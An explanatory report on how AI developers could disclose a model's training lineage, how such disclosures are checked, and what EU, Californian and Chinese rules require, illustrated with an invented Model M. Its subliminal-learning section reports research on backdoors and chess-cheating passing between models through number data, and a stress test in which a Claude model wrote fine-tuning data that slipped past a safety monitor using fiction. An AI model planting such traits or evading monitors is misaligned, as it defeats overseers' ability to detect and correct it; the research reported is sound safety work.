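# Disclosure of AI training lineage across countries: what developers can reveal, how it can be checked, and why they hold back

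## What training lineage is and why people want to know it

The training lineage of an AI model is the record of the earlier models, datasets and training stages that went into it. Most developers start from a model that somebody else has trained and add their own data. They may also borrow part of a second model and use others to write or check the data.

The natural way to record a lineage is as a graph. Each model and dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first contributed to the second, with a label for the kind of contribution. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications on the origins of language models' data, describes such graphs, called provenance graphs, as the usual way to document how information flows through a complicated process. Two conventions make the graph workable for models. First, each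 version of a model gets its own point, because a developer may use version 2 to write training data for version 3, and if they shared a point, the arrow would lead back to where it started. Second, lineage includes indirect contributions. If A contributed to B and B to C, then A belongs to C's lineage, even if C's developer has never heard of A.

The labels on the arrows distinguish weight descent from behavioural descent. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts (billions of them in a large language model). In weight descent, the new model contains some of the old model's weights, altered or not. In behavioural descent, it contains none of them but has picked up some of the old model's skills, habits or preferences.

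### Links that carry weights

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, starts from random weights and uses a very broad collection of text. Continued pretraining takes the finished weights and trains them further in the same way, often on a language or subject that the original data covered thinly. This may change every weight, but each one starts at the value it had after the earlier training.

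Fine-tuning uses a smaller and narrower dataset, typically questions paired with good answers. It can adjust all the weights too. A cheap and popular variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add on top. Where the base model has a matrix of weights W₀, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared narrow dimension (the "rank"), and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million unchanged, so the base model remains intact.

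Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight with its counterpart. It works best when the parent models descend from the same base model, so they often do. Conversion involves little or no training. The most common form is quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware.

A developer can also copy only part of a model. For example, a chatbot that accepts photographs needs an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language part can process. Many developers use an existing encoder, in which case weight descent applies only to that part.

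### Links that carry only behaviour

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be text, which anyone with an account can collect, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities provide far more information per example, but owners of closed models seldom release them in full. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and it contains none of the teacher's weights.

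A model can shape another without writing any of its training data. Developers use models to decide which web pages enter a dataset and to score a new model's answers so that further training reinforces the high-scoring ones. Chatbot-written text is also widespread on the web, so developers who collect web pages will pick it up whether or not they want to.

People disagree about whether graders, filters and stray text belong in a lineage. The networking company Cisco has published a rulebook, the Model Provenance Constitution, for deciding when two models are related. It bases this on weights, so shared design, shared training data and similar test scores do not count. Llama 2 and Open LLaMA, for example, have the same architecture but come from separate training runs, so the rulebook treats them as unrelated. Distillation does count, as "indirect descent", which is slightly inconsistent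 with the emphasis on weights. Cisco's list of nine mechanisms does not include graders, filters or accidental text. In doubtful cases the rulebook defaults to "unrelated". Cisco reasons that a false accusation of breaking a licence does immediate harm, while later audits can catch a missed link.

Hohensinner and colleagues use a much broader definition, which includes all data that a model takes in during training, fine-tuning and alignment. They warn that filtering or annotating data with a model whose own sources are secret may introduce new problems. They also say that training a model on another model's text creates a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

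This disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone enforcing a licence wants a short list that will stand up to challenge, while someone tracing the source of an odd behaviour wants every influence. There seems to be a good case for including graders and filters, because the developer chose them, knows their names, and can easily record them. Chatbot text that enters the dataset by accident is harder to record, since nobody can say which of many chatbots wrote a given forum post. It makes more sense to treat such text as a property of the dataset, recording when the developer collected the data and what it did to remove machine-written pages, than to link it to any particular model.

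### An invented example: Model M

Model M is fictional, but each step used to make it is ordinary. Its developer downloads a base model from a company in another country. The base model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, and training it took 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer adds 4 × 10²³ operations of continued pretraining on its own text. It then fine-tunes the result on 200,000 answers from a closed rival model, uses a third model to grade M's answers during the last stage of training, and takes the image encoder from a fourth.

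| Source | What it contributed to Model M | Are its weights inside M? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | The starting weights | Yes, altered by later training |
| Developer's own text | 4 × 10²³ operations of continued pretraining | Not applicable: a dataset |
| Closed rival model | 200,000 answers for fine-tuning | No |
| Third model | Scores for M's answers | No |
| Fourth model | The image encoder | Yes, the encoder only |

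The developer's continued pretraining took 40% as much computation as the base model, or about 29% of the combined 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. There is no technical answer to whether that makes M a new model or a modified old one. M's lineage also extends beyond these immediate sources. The base model may have had its own teacher and grader models, and the rival model certainly has a lineage that its owner keeps private. M's developer can disclose only what it was able to find out.

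### How common such models are

The best figures on derivative models, those built from another model's weights, come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It describes a new layer of intermediaries between the companies that train base models and the people who run them. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models in more efficient formats accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. That figure excludes everyone else's fine-tunes and merges, so derivative models' total share of downloads must be higher.

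For a closer look, the researchers annotated 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which together account for about half of all downloads. Quantized models were practically absent up to 2022 and made up 12.2% of these downloads in 2025. Models that used LoRA or a similar method rose from 0.7% to 8.8%. Merged models peaked at 3.8% in 2023 and had fallen to 1.3% by 2025. (A model can fall into several of these categories, so the shares do not add up to a total.)

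Openness about data, by contrast, declined. Models whose developers had not disclosed their training data accounted for 9.8% of downloads up to 2022 and 43.1% in 2025, while the share with data both disclosed and available fell from 79.3% to 39.8%. These percentages cover original and derivative models together, not derivatives alone. But a derivative model inherits its base model's gaps in disclosure. M's developer could publish all of its own training text, and its customers would still learn nothing about the first 10²⁴ operations of training. The website's metadata often didn't record which model a derivative came from, so Longpre and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour to trace it.

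### Who wants to know, and what for

Customers mostly care about weight descent. According to Cisco, a security team needs to know whether a model it has deployed inherits a known vulnerability, and a compliance team needs to know whether a licence further up the chain binds the company. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger) in M's base model. A bank that runs M has reason to worry, because continued pretraining is not guaranteed to remove the backdoor. Without a record of M's lineage, the bank may never realise that its own system could be affected.

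Rights holders face a similar problem. An author whose novel was in the base model's training data will not find it in any list of the text that M's developer collected. Distillation can make the source even harder to trace because, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, a teacher model may have been trained on proprietary material by accident and can pass it on to the student. They also find no general method yet for erasing particular data from a trained model. A person who wants their data removed would therefore have to seek its removal from the models derived from the original as well as from the original itself.

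Upstream developers, the ones whose models others build on, want credit and compliance with their terms. Longpre and colleagues found that licences requiring attribution covered 0.2% of downloads up to 2022 and 3.0% in 2025. The owner of the closed rival has a stronger interest, because it would want to know that a competitor trained on 200,000 of its model's answers. Accusations of such training have become common in the industry.

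Lineage helps a regulator determine who is responsible for what. M's developer did 29% of the pretraining and knows little about the rest, which a company in another country did, perhaps beyond the regulator's reach. If that base model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator also needs to know which products on its own market descend from it, and a description of the base model alone won't identify them.

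### Safety research and subliminal learning

Safety researchers also care about lineage because of a set of experiments on distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a model (the teacher) to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the rest (10,000 examples in the replications with open-weight models). They then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It often names the teacher's animal, even though its fine-tuning data contains neither the instruction nor the word "owl".

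In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At the best-performing LoRA rank, a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the share dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training.

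The same route can transmit backdoors and cheating as well as harmless animal preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. In another test, the teacher was a model that the researchers had steered into cheating at chess by tampering with the game. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the unmodified model. Both results relied on the teacher's next-token probabilities. The French backdoor also transferred through plain text, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate was at most 17.0%.

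Lineage matters here because the transfer depends heavily on a shared base model. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained students only on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A student with a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

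Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction. They can approximate this shift by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to that activity. The shift slightly changes which random numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internals can best imitate the teacher's numbers by learning the same shift, so it also learns to love cats. In a model with different internals, the direction that means "cats" affects the numbers it writes differently, so imitating the teacher's numbers doesn't teach it to love cats. This explanation is probably incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a single steering vector reproduced only a narrower version of the skills their students had learned.

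The leak can also occur between models with different bases, though it is then usually tiny. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of small students and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial random weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one such student gained 61.1 points. These were mostly models of 160 million parameters, however, and in Pythia the strongest cross-model results often came after so much training that the student's general ability had begun to decline.

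Researchers also disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and concluded that it is an unstable channel. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. It seems that subliminal learning is real but erratic, and that nobody can yet predict its strength in a commercial training run.

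The experiments also bear on the dispute about graders. In a second set-up, Tang and colleagues had the student write its own text while the teacher only supplied its next-token probabilities at each position. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, so a model can transmit a trait without writing any of the training data. But a typical grader provides far less information, because it returns one score for a whole answer. Much of the signal also came from the probabilities of animal names, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded those names. The result is some reason to record graders in a lineage, but it is not evidence that an ordinary grader transmits its preferences.

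Model M's developer does not know which base model the closed rival was built from, and what the rival's 200,000 answers could carry depends on it. If the rival grew from a different base than M, the answers probably carry little beyond their visible content. If the rival's owner quietly started from the same open-weight model as M, the answers could also carry traits that no reader would spot. Knowing the base model can also help detect such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify them from a student's LoRA correction and its base model, without access to the data that the teacher wrote.

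Screening the data does not replace knowing who wrote it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which a Claude model had to write fine-tuning examples that got past a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor beforehand. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

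## What developers could disclose, and to whom

A lineage statement is a developer's written account of a model's training lineage. It could cover the base model and its version, any teacher models and how much data came from each, reused components, the models that graded answers or filtered data, the training data, the training stages, the computation each stage used, and what has stayed the same since the previous release. Some of this is harmless to publish, but other parts would help a competitor or give a rights holder evidence for a lawsuit, so developers will probably leave those parts out of any public statement.

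Developers could give different readers different versions of a disclosure. NTIA's *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, sets out the general principle that the form and scope of information should suit the audience and the level of risk.

### Four levels of access

Public statements are the only form of disclosure that reaches people with no bargaining power, such as novelists, academic researchers and small companies abroad, but they also reach competitors and claimants' lawyers.

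Customers can see more if they agree by contract to keep it confidential, and they may not need the record itself. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the example of a European company that worries about privacy law. It could ask its supplier to attest that the training datasets meet certain requirements, without asking for a list of the datasets. Similarly, US government contractors must already certify that they don't use hardware components from three particular Chinese companies. But customers mostly have to take the supplier's word for it, although contract law and the law on false claims offer some remedy. A fact that a developer tells thousands of customers also won't stay secret for long.

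Regulators can receive names and exact figures in confidence. Unlike customers, they can also compare statements from different companies. If M's developer names the closed rival as a teacher, a regulator that also holds the rival's statement can see whether the two models share a base. But a regulator with only the statements has no proof that either is true.

Auditors with direct access inspect the logs, data and code, then report a conclusion without handing them over. This gives the strongest assurance but costs the most, and auditors can inspect only what the developer has kept.

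At every level, an empty field should come with an explanation. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record missing information as a "known unknown", whether they lack it or are withholding it. It would be better to label the two cases "unknown" and "withheld", so that customers can see whether the supplier has the answer or they need to ask somebody further up the chain.

### The models behind a model

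The base model's name and version are probably the most useful entry, and the developer gives up little by disclosing them. Customers can check them against security warnings and licence terms. Competitors learn little, because even if they downloaded the same base model, they would still lack M's data and later training. The main risks to M's developer are a licence dispute and, if it has marketed M as entirely its own work, embarrassment.

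An entry that gives only a family name, such as "Llama", leaves out a lot, because the name covers many models with different licences and flaws. Friedman and Leiserson also warn that names are not unique and that organisations abbreviate them inconsistently. They recommend adding an identifier such as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. They say suppliers could provide model lineage today, though merging or extensive retraining can make it hard to describe precisely.

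Naming the teacher model is more sensitive, because it reveals to competitors part of how the model was trained and gives the teacher's owner evidence if the terms of service forbid training on the teacher's answers. But less detailed disclosure still works quite well. An order of magnitude is usually enough for the amount of data, provided the developer says whether the teacher supplied text or next-token probabilities. That matters because Dubiński and colleagues' French backdoor passed far more readily through probabilities than through text.

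Much of the safety value of disclosing the teacher's identity comes from learning whether teacher and student share a base model. A developer could answer that question with "yes", "no" or "unknown" without naming the teacher. M's developer would have to answer "unknown", because the rival keeps its own lineage private.

A reused component, such as M's image encoder, matters for much the same reasons as a base model. A customer who is told only "third-party image encoder" knows there is a dependency but can't tell whether a particular security warning applies to it. The exact version would help them check, but it also reveals something about the design of a closed product, so it seems reasonable to disclose it only to customers. There is much less to protect if anyone can download M's weights.

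Grader and filter models matter most to people studying where a model's behaviour comes from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that users can't tell whether a model's refusals and its treatment of moral questions come from its own developer or from some upstream system. A grader's scoring instructions are more sensitive than its name, because they would help a competitor copy that stage of training. There is little evidence that an ordinary grader passes on its preferences, so it could be enough to tell the public that a grader was used, at which stage, and whether it was the developer's own.

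### Data, stages and compute

Developers can choose from a much wider range of detail when describing data than when describing models. The scale that Longpre and colleagues gave their annotators starts with no disclosure, followed by a general description such as "web data", and then a detailed list of sources that remain private. For a derivative model, the annotators counted only the data that its developer had added. The scale therefore doesn't capture what the base model's developer left undisclosed, so a lineage statement needs separate entries for added and inherited data.

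Broad categories of training data satisfy most customers, who may want to know, for example, whether the data included medical records. They are nearly useless to a novelist who needs to know whether one book was included. But a full list of sources shows competitors where to look for data, and it may give litigants something close to an admission. A lookup service that answers yes or no about a single title could be a good compromise. Friedman and Leiserson describe a similar arrangement in which customers ask a supplier about specific components. A lookup service would still help litigants, but only those who ask about their own work.

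Developers can easily disclose when they collected their training data, and the dates reveal little sensitive information. Users can infer from them where the model's knowledge probably ends, and researchers can make a rough estimate of how much chatbot-written text the web pages contain. The month or quarter is precise enough.

Some facts about a dataset are hard to record even for a willing developer. Friedman and Leiserson include among these its original sources, the earlier datasets it was built from, its country of origin and its processing history. Many datasets combine material from several countries, and the current holder may not know how a previous owner cleaned the data.

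A developer can commit to a dataset without showing it to anyone. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) calls this "binding" as opposed to "exposure". The developer publishes a hash of the dataset, and an auditor who later receives the data can check that it matches the hash. The hash reveals almost nothing about private text, though anyone with an identical copy of the dataset could tell that the hashes match. Very large datasets are awkward to hash, especially if they keep changing.

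Developers can safely publish the names of their training stages, because a sequence such as continued pretraining, then fine-tuning, then training on graded answers describes thousands of models. The valuable details are the settings and the exact mixture of data, which few readers outside the company could use.

Compute per stage reveals more than it seems to. A common rule of thumb for language models is

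C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens of training text. Suppose M has 70 billion weights. Anyone who knows that its continued pretraining took 4 × 10²³ operations can work out that the developer used about 950 billion tokens. If the developer says only "between 10²³ and 10²⁴", the answer could be anywhere from 240 billion to 2.4 trillion. For a regulator, a range is often enough. Chae and colleagues note that the main European and Californian duties on safety risks begin at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and M's total of 1.4 × 10²⁴ is well below both. A developer that gives a percentage instead has to say whether it means a share of the base model's compute or of the combined total.

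Compute is also a poor measure of how much a training stage influences a model. If the rival's 200,000 answers average 500 tokens each and the developer trains on them once, the fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the continued pretraining, but it may well have more effect on how M talks to its users. A statement that listed only the stages that used the most compute would leave out this fine-tuning.

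The last field states what has not changed since the previous release, so that earlier checks need not be repeated. If M's developer later repeats only the fine-tuning and calls the result M 1.1, the bank needs to test the model's behaviour again but can keep its earlier findings about the base model's licence. The entry may show competitors that an apparently new product is a minor update. A yes or no for each field would be nearly as useful as a detailed answer.

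### A completed statement for Model M

The table places each field at the most open level of disclosure where sharing the full entry seems reasonable. Some details of M's data are newly invented.

| Field | Who sees the full entry, and why | Full entry for Model M | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public: customers need the exact version, and rivals learn little | Name, version and hash; its own teachers and graders unknown | Same as the full entry |
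| Teacher models | Regulators: the name invites a claim from the rival, and regulators can compare statements | Closed rival, named with version; 200,000 text answers | One outside closed model; 100,000 to 1 million text answers; shared base model: unknown |
| Reused components | Customers: they need to match security warnings, but the version reveals design choices | Fourth model's image encoder, with version and hash | Outside image encoder |
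| Graders and filters | Auditors: scoring instructions reveal the training method | Third model, named, with its scoring instructions; no filter models | An outside model graded answers in the last stage |
| Data | Regulators: a list of sources helps litigants and competitors | Named websites and news archives, with hashes; base model's data unknown | Web pages and licensed news, January 2024 to March 2026; base model's data unknown |
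| Training stages | Public: the sequence is ordinary | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, training on graded answers | Same as the full entry |
| Compute per stage | Regulators: exact figures reveal the amount of data | Base model 1.0 × 10²⁴; continued pretraining 4 × 10²³; fine-tuning about 4 × 10¹⁹; graded training from the developer's logs | Continued pretraining between 10²³ and 10²⁴; later stages below 10²² |
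| Unchanged since last release | Public: it saves customers repeated tests | First release | Same as the full entry |

It is least clear who should be told the teacher model's name. Publishing it would help researchers and would be fairer to the rival that built the model. But a rule requiring publication might lead developers to stop keeping records of where their fine-tuning data came from.

### Formats that could carry the statement

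The main form of documentation on Hugging Face is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short summary of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Datasheets do a similar job for datasets, as do data cards, which *MetaGAI* (2026) traces to 2022. These documents are mostly prose, and their quality varies widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of 238 words. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models. But the cards rarely follow any standard in disclosing how other models influenced a model through distillation, synthetic data or AI feedback, which Chae and colleagues call the "hidden heritage" problem. They propose a new card that includes upstream models.

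A bill of materials has a more rigid format than a prose description. Manufacturers use the term for a list of a product's parts, and software companies adopted it for machine-readable lists of the code in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. If a backdoor is discovered in a base model, a bank with hundreds of AI systems could search all of their lists for that model, which would be harder with prose. A developer can also digitally sign the list so that readers can detect later changes.

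SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, gained profiles for AI and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a volunteer group considered 103 fields and kept 36, putting ease of adoption ahead of completeness. SPDX records lineage as links between items, like the arrows in a provenance graph. Its *RelationshipType* list includes "descendantOf", which suits a base model, but no link specifically for a teacher. M's developer could record a teacher indirectly, by stating that the rival "generates" a dataset and that M was "trainedOn" that dataset. The developer could also leave out both links, because the conditions specific to SPDX's *AI* profile require only licence information. In January 2026 SPDX (2026) released a draft of version 3.1 for testing. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the draft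 increases the number of link types from 59 to 76.

CycloneDX, the competing standard, has a clear place for base models. A model's "pedigree" lists its "ancestors", and in the example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* the ancestor's entry links to its own bill of materials, so a reader can trace the lineage back. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, lists fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters as common reasons for deriving one model from another, but does not include distillation. M's developer could still enter the rival as an ancestor, but a customer might then conclude that M contains the rival's weights. It would be clearer to list the 200,000 answers as a dataset and name the rival as their source.

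*SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) does mention teacher models. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries backed the guidelines, which were published in May 2026 and contain 50 elements in seven groups. The "Model description" element covers a model's lineage, and its examples include "models used for distillation or finetuning". But this is one example in a broad descriptive field that also covers capabilities and limitations. Two developers could fill it in quite differently, and it would be hard for software to distinguish a teacher from a base model.

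The G7 elements are also "not mandatory", and Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list can hardly serve as a minimum. They add that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to complete consistently. The text may improve, since the French agency ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects it to change as the technology does. None of these formats has dedicated links for teachers and graders, so developers can record them only by improvising. Adding such links would be a small change.

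### How much is it reasonable to ask for?

Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that developers should have to disclose very little. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, published the proposal. Perault is concerned that disclosure rules cost a startup proportionally more than a large company with thousands of lawyers, especially if the rules differ between US states. Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet with items such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, its release date, supported languages, the company's headquarters location, a link to the terms of service, and standard test scores. None of these examples covers lineage. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model would be exempt, because they can't reliably say how the base model was trained.

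Cost is a weak argument against naming a base model, though the point is otherwise fair. M's developer knows which model it downloaded and could write the name down in a minute. Perault accepts that rules for downstream developers could cover "facts they actually know", and the base model's name is one of them. Without that name, the label could mislead. Perault suggests that some customers may prefer a model from a particular country, but M's label would show only where its developer has its headquarters, while the company that did 71% of the pretraining is in another country.

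Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a detailed list of data sources shows what went into a dataset but not why, which gives people little basis for contesting the choice. For example, the large AI companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find and prioritise new pages. Research on crawlers suggests that their methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. *ES-Trace* (2026) offers some support for Orr's argument. It checked the model cards of code-writing models for 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and found that six, mostly about social and labour issues, were largely missing.

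Orr is right that a list of sources leaves out important decisions. This is another reason to record filter models, which help determine what enters the dataset. Explanations of these decisions are harder to obtain. Orr observes that dataset documentation tends to turn a messy process into a tidy story after the fact, and a field headed "rationale" would probably produce more such stories. Auditors would learn more if they could read the notes and messages that developers wrote at the time. There may also be a legal obstacle to requiring explanations. Perault argues that US courts tend to accept compelled commercial disclosures when they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and to reject those that make a company express a view. The name of a base model should pass that test more easily than an explanation of why the developer preferred one source to another.

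Others would release everything. The best-known example of full release is OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Seattle non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. Outsiders then don't have to trust the developer's summary, and they can run checks that even the most detailed lineage statement doesn't allow. A novelist can search the data for a book, and a researcher can remove part of the data, train again and see what changes.

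OLMo shows that full release is feasible, but its developer is a non-profit, which has much less to lose from it than a company that sells access to its models. Some data can't be released because its license requires the developer to keep it private or because it contains personal information. M's developer could not release everything because it has never seen the base model's data. If it had built M on OLMo, it could have linked to that data in the table instead of writing "unknown".

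## What the laws of different jurisdictions require

The EU, California and China all require some developers to disclose how they made their models, but none requires a lineage statement as full as Model M's. The rules mostly cover training data, probably because lawmakers were responding to worries about copyright, personal information and harmful content. Only the EU makes developers publish the names of some earlier models, in two boxes on a form that is otherwise about data.

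### Three documents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its disclosure duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many products. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not the model is free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. M's total of 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations is well above that threshold. Providers outside the EU have the same duties and usually must also appoint a representative in the EU.

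Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law and three documents, each for a different group of readers.

The provider must keep a technical file up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, on request. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the file's minimum contents. These include the model's architecture, its training methods, the computation used and the main design choices "including the rationale", as well as the data's type, provenance and quantity and how the provider obtained and selected it. This partly answers Orr's complaint that lists of sources never explain a developer's choices, although only regulators can read the explanation.

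The annex doesn't mention earlier models. A regulator might still learn about some of them from the entry on provenance, since the obvious origin to list for M's 200,000 fine-tuning answers is the rival model that generated them. But a less forthcoming provider could write "synthetic data" there and claim to have answered. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, has a more specific documentation form, with an entry where signatories list any general-purpose models they modified to make their own.

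Providers must offer a shorter document to companies that build products on their models, even if those companies don't request it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists its contents, including the licence, the architecture, the number of parameters and the type and provenance of the training data. A company that turns M into a customer-service assistant for banks would receive this document. It might not include the base model's name, and M's developer may withhold trade secrets.

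Anyone can read the third document, the public summary of training content. The provider must publish it by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model.

### Earlier models in the public summary

Providers have to write the public summary using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has sections for general information, data sources and data processing.

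Most of the form is about data, and the level of detail depends on the source. Providers have to name large public datasets. For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to say whether they used any, on the reasoning that those rights holders already know. They name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them. For web pages they collected themselves, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If M's developer had collected pages from two million domains, it would have to list 200,000 as a large company but only 1,000 as a small one.

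The form records quantities in very broad ranges. M's developer used about 950 billion tokens of text in continued pretraining, but the matching box covers anything from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so nobody could work out the training compute from it.

The first of the two boxes about earlier models, "Model dependencies", applies if a model was made by modifying one or more general-purpose models already on the EU market. The provider names those models and their versions, and links to their summaries where these exist. M's developer would name its base model here. The rest of the summary would cover only the data that the developer added, so a novelist would have to follow the link to learn anything about the first 10²⁴ operations of training.

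The other box, in the section on synthetic data, covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", such as through distillation or AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider must name any general-purpose model that generated such data and is available on the market. M's developer would therefore have to name the closed rival publicly. It should probably name its grader too, since scoring answers for reinforcement learning is a common form of AI feedback, though it has some room to argue that a score is not "synthetic data".

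So the EU goes further in one respect than the completed statement for Model M in the previous section, which reserved the teacher's name for regulators. The Commission's reasoning is mostly about competition. It says companies may want to know whether others have used their models for distillation, and that this could make markets more transparent. In the notice, the Commission also presents the box as a compromise with trade secrecy, because providers give a name but not the amount of data or how they used it.

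The form still misses quite a lot. It excludes models that clean or enrich data, so a provider doesn't have to disclose its filter models, even if they determined which pages entered the dataset. A separate box covers the removal of illegal content, which sometimes involves a classifier, but it requires only a general description. M's developer probably wouldn't have to mention the image encoder it took from a fourth model either, because an encoder on its own is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model and isn't training data.

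Providers also have to disclose much less about teacher models that are not on the market. They must give "information about" such a model, which can include a general description of its training data, but the form doesn't expressly require the model's name. This matters because the largest developers have strong unreleased models and can use them to train the ones they sell.

A third gap depends on who collected the teacher's answers. Suppose M's developer had downloaded the same 200,000 answers from a public website instead of questioning the rival itself. Public datasets go in a different section of the form, even when their content is synthetic, and providers name only the "large" ones, meaning those over 3% of all the public data of that type they used. At 500 tokens each, the answers come to 100 million tokens. If the developer also used 50 billion tokens of other public text, the answers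 would make up about 0.2% of the total. A general description would be enough, and the summary could omit the rival's name even though the training was identical. Providers have to complete the form in good faith, but a developer who followed these instructions exactly would have a decent defence.

The Commission recommends that providers go slightly beyond the form by telling rights holders, on request, whether they collected training data from a particular website. This disclosure resembles the lookup service suggested in the previous section, but it is voluntary and works by website, so a novelist could ask about a library of pirated books but not about a particular novel.

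### When a modified model counts as a new one

All of this applies to M's developer only if it is a provider, and most people who modify a model are not. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For M, the calculation is

threshold = ⅓ × (1.0 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ operations

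M's continued pretraining took 4 × 10²³, or 40% of the original, so M's developer is a provider. A developer who instead calculated the share of the combined total would get 29% and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to disclose.

M's developer can make this calculation because it knows how much computation the base model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. (The Act presumes systemic risk, roughly the potential for large-scale harm, above 10²⁵ operations.) Without that figure, M's developer would be at twelve times the ordinary threshold. Keeping a base model's computation secret can therefore bring more of its descendants under the law. This is slightly odd, but sensible if the aim is to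 stop modifiers from pleading ignorance.

The test does not apply to a company that keeps training its own model. The European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that only downstream companies can cross the threshold and create a new model. If the base model's developer had done M's continued pretraining itself, it would have updated its existing documents. Updates to the public summary are due every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes the content.

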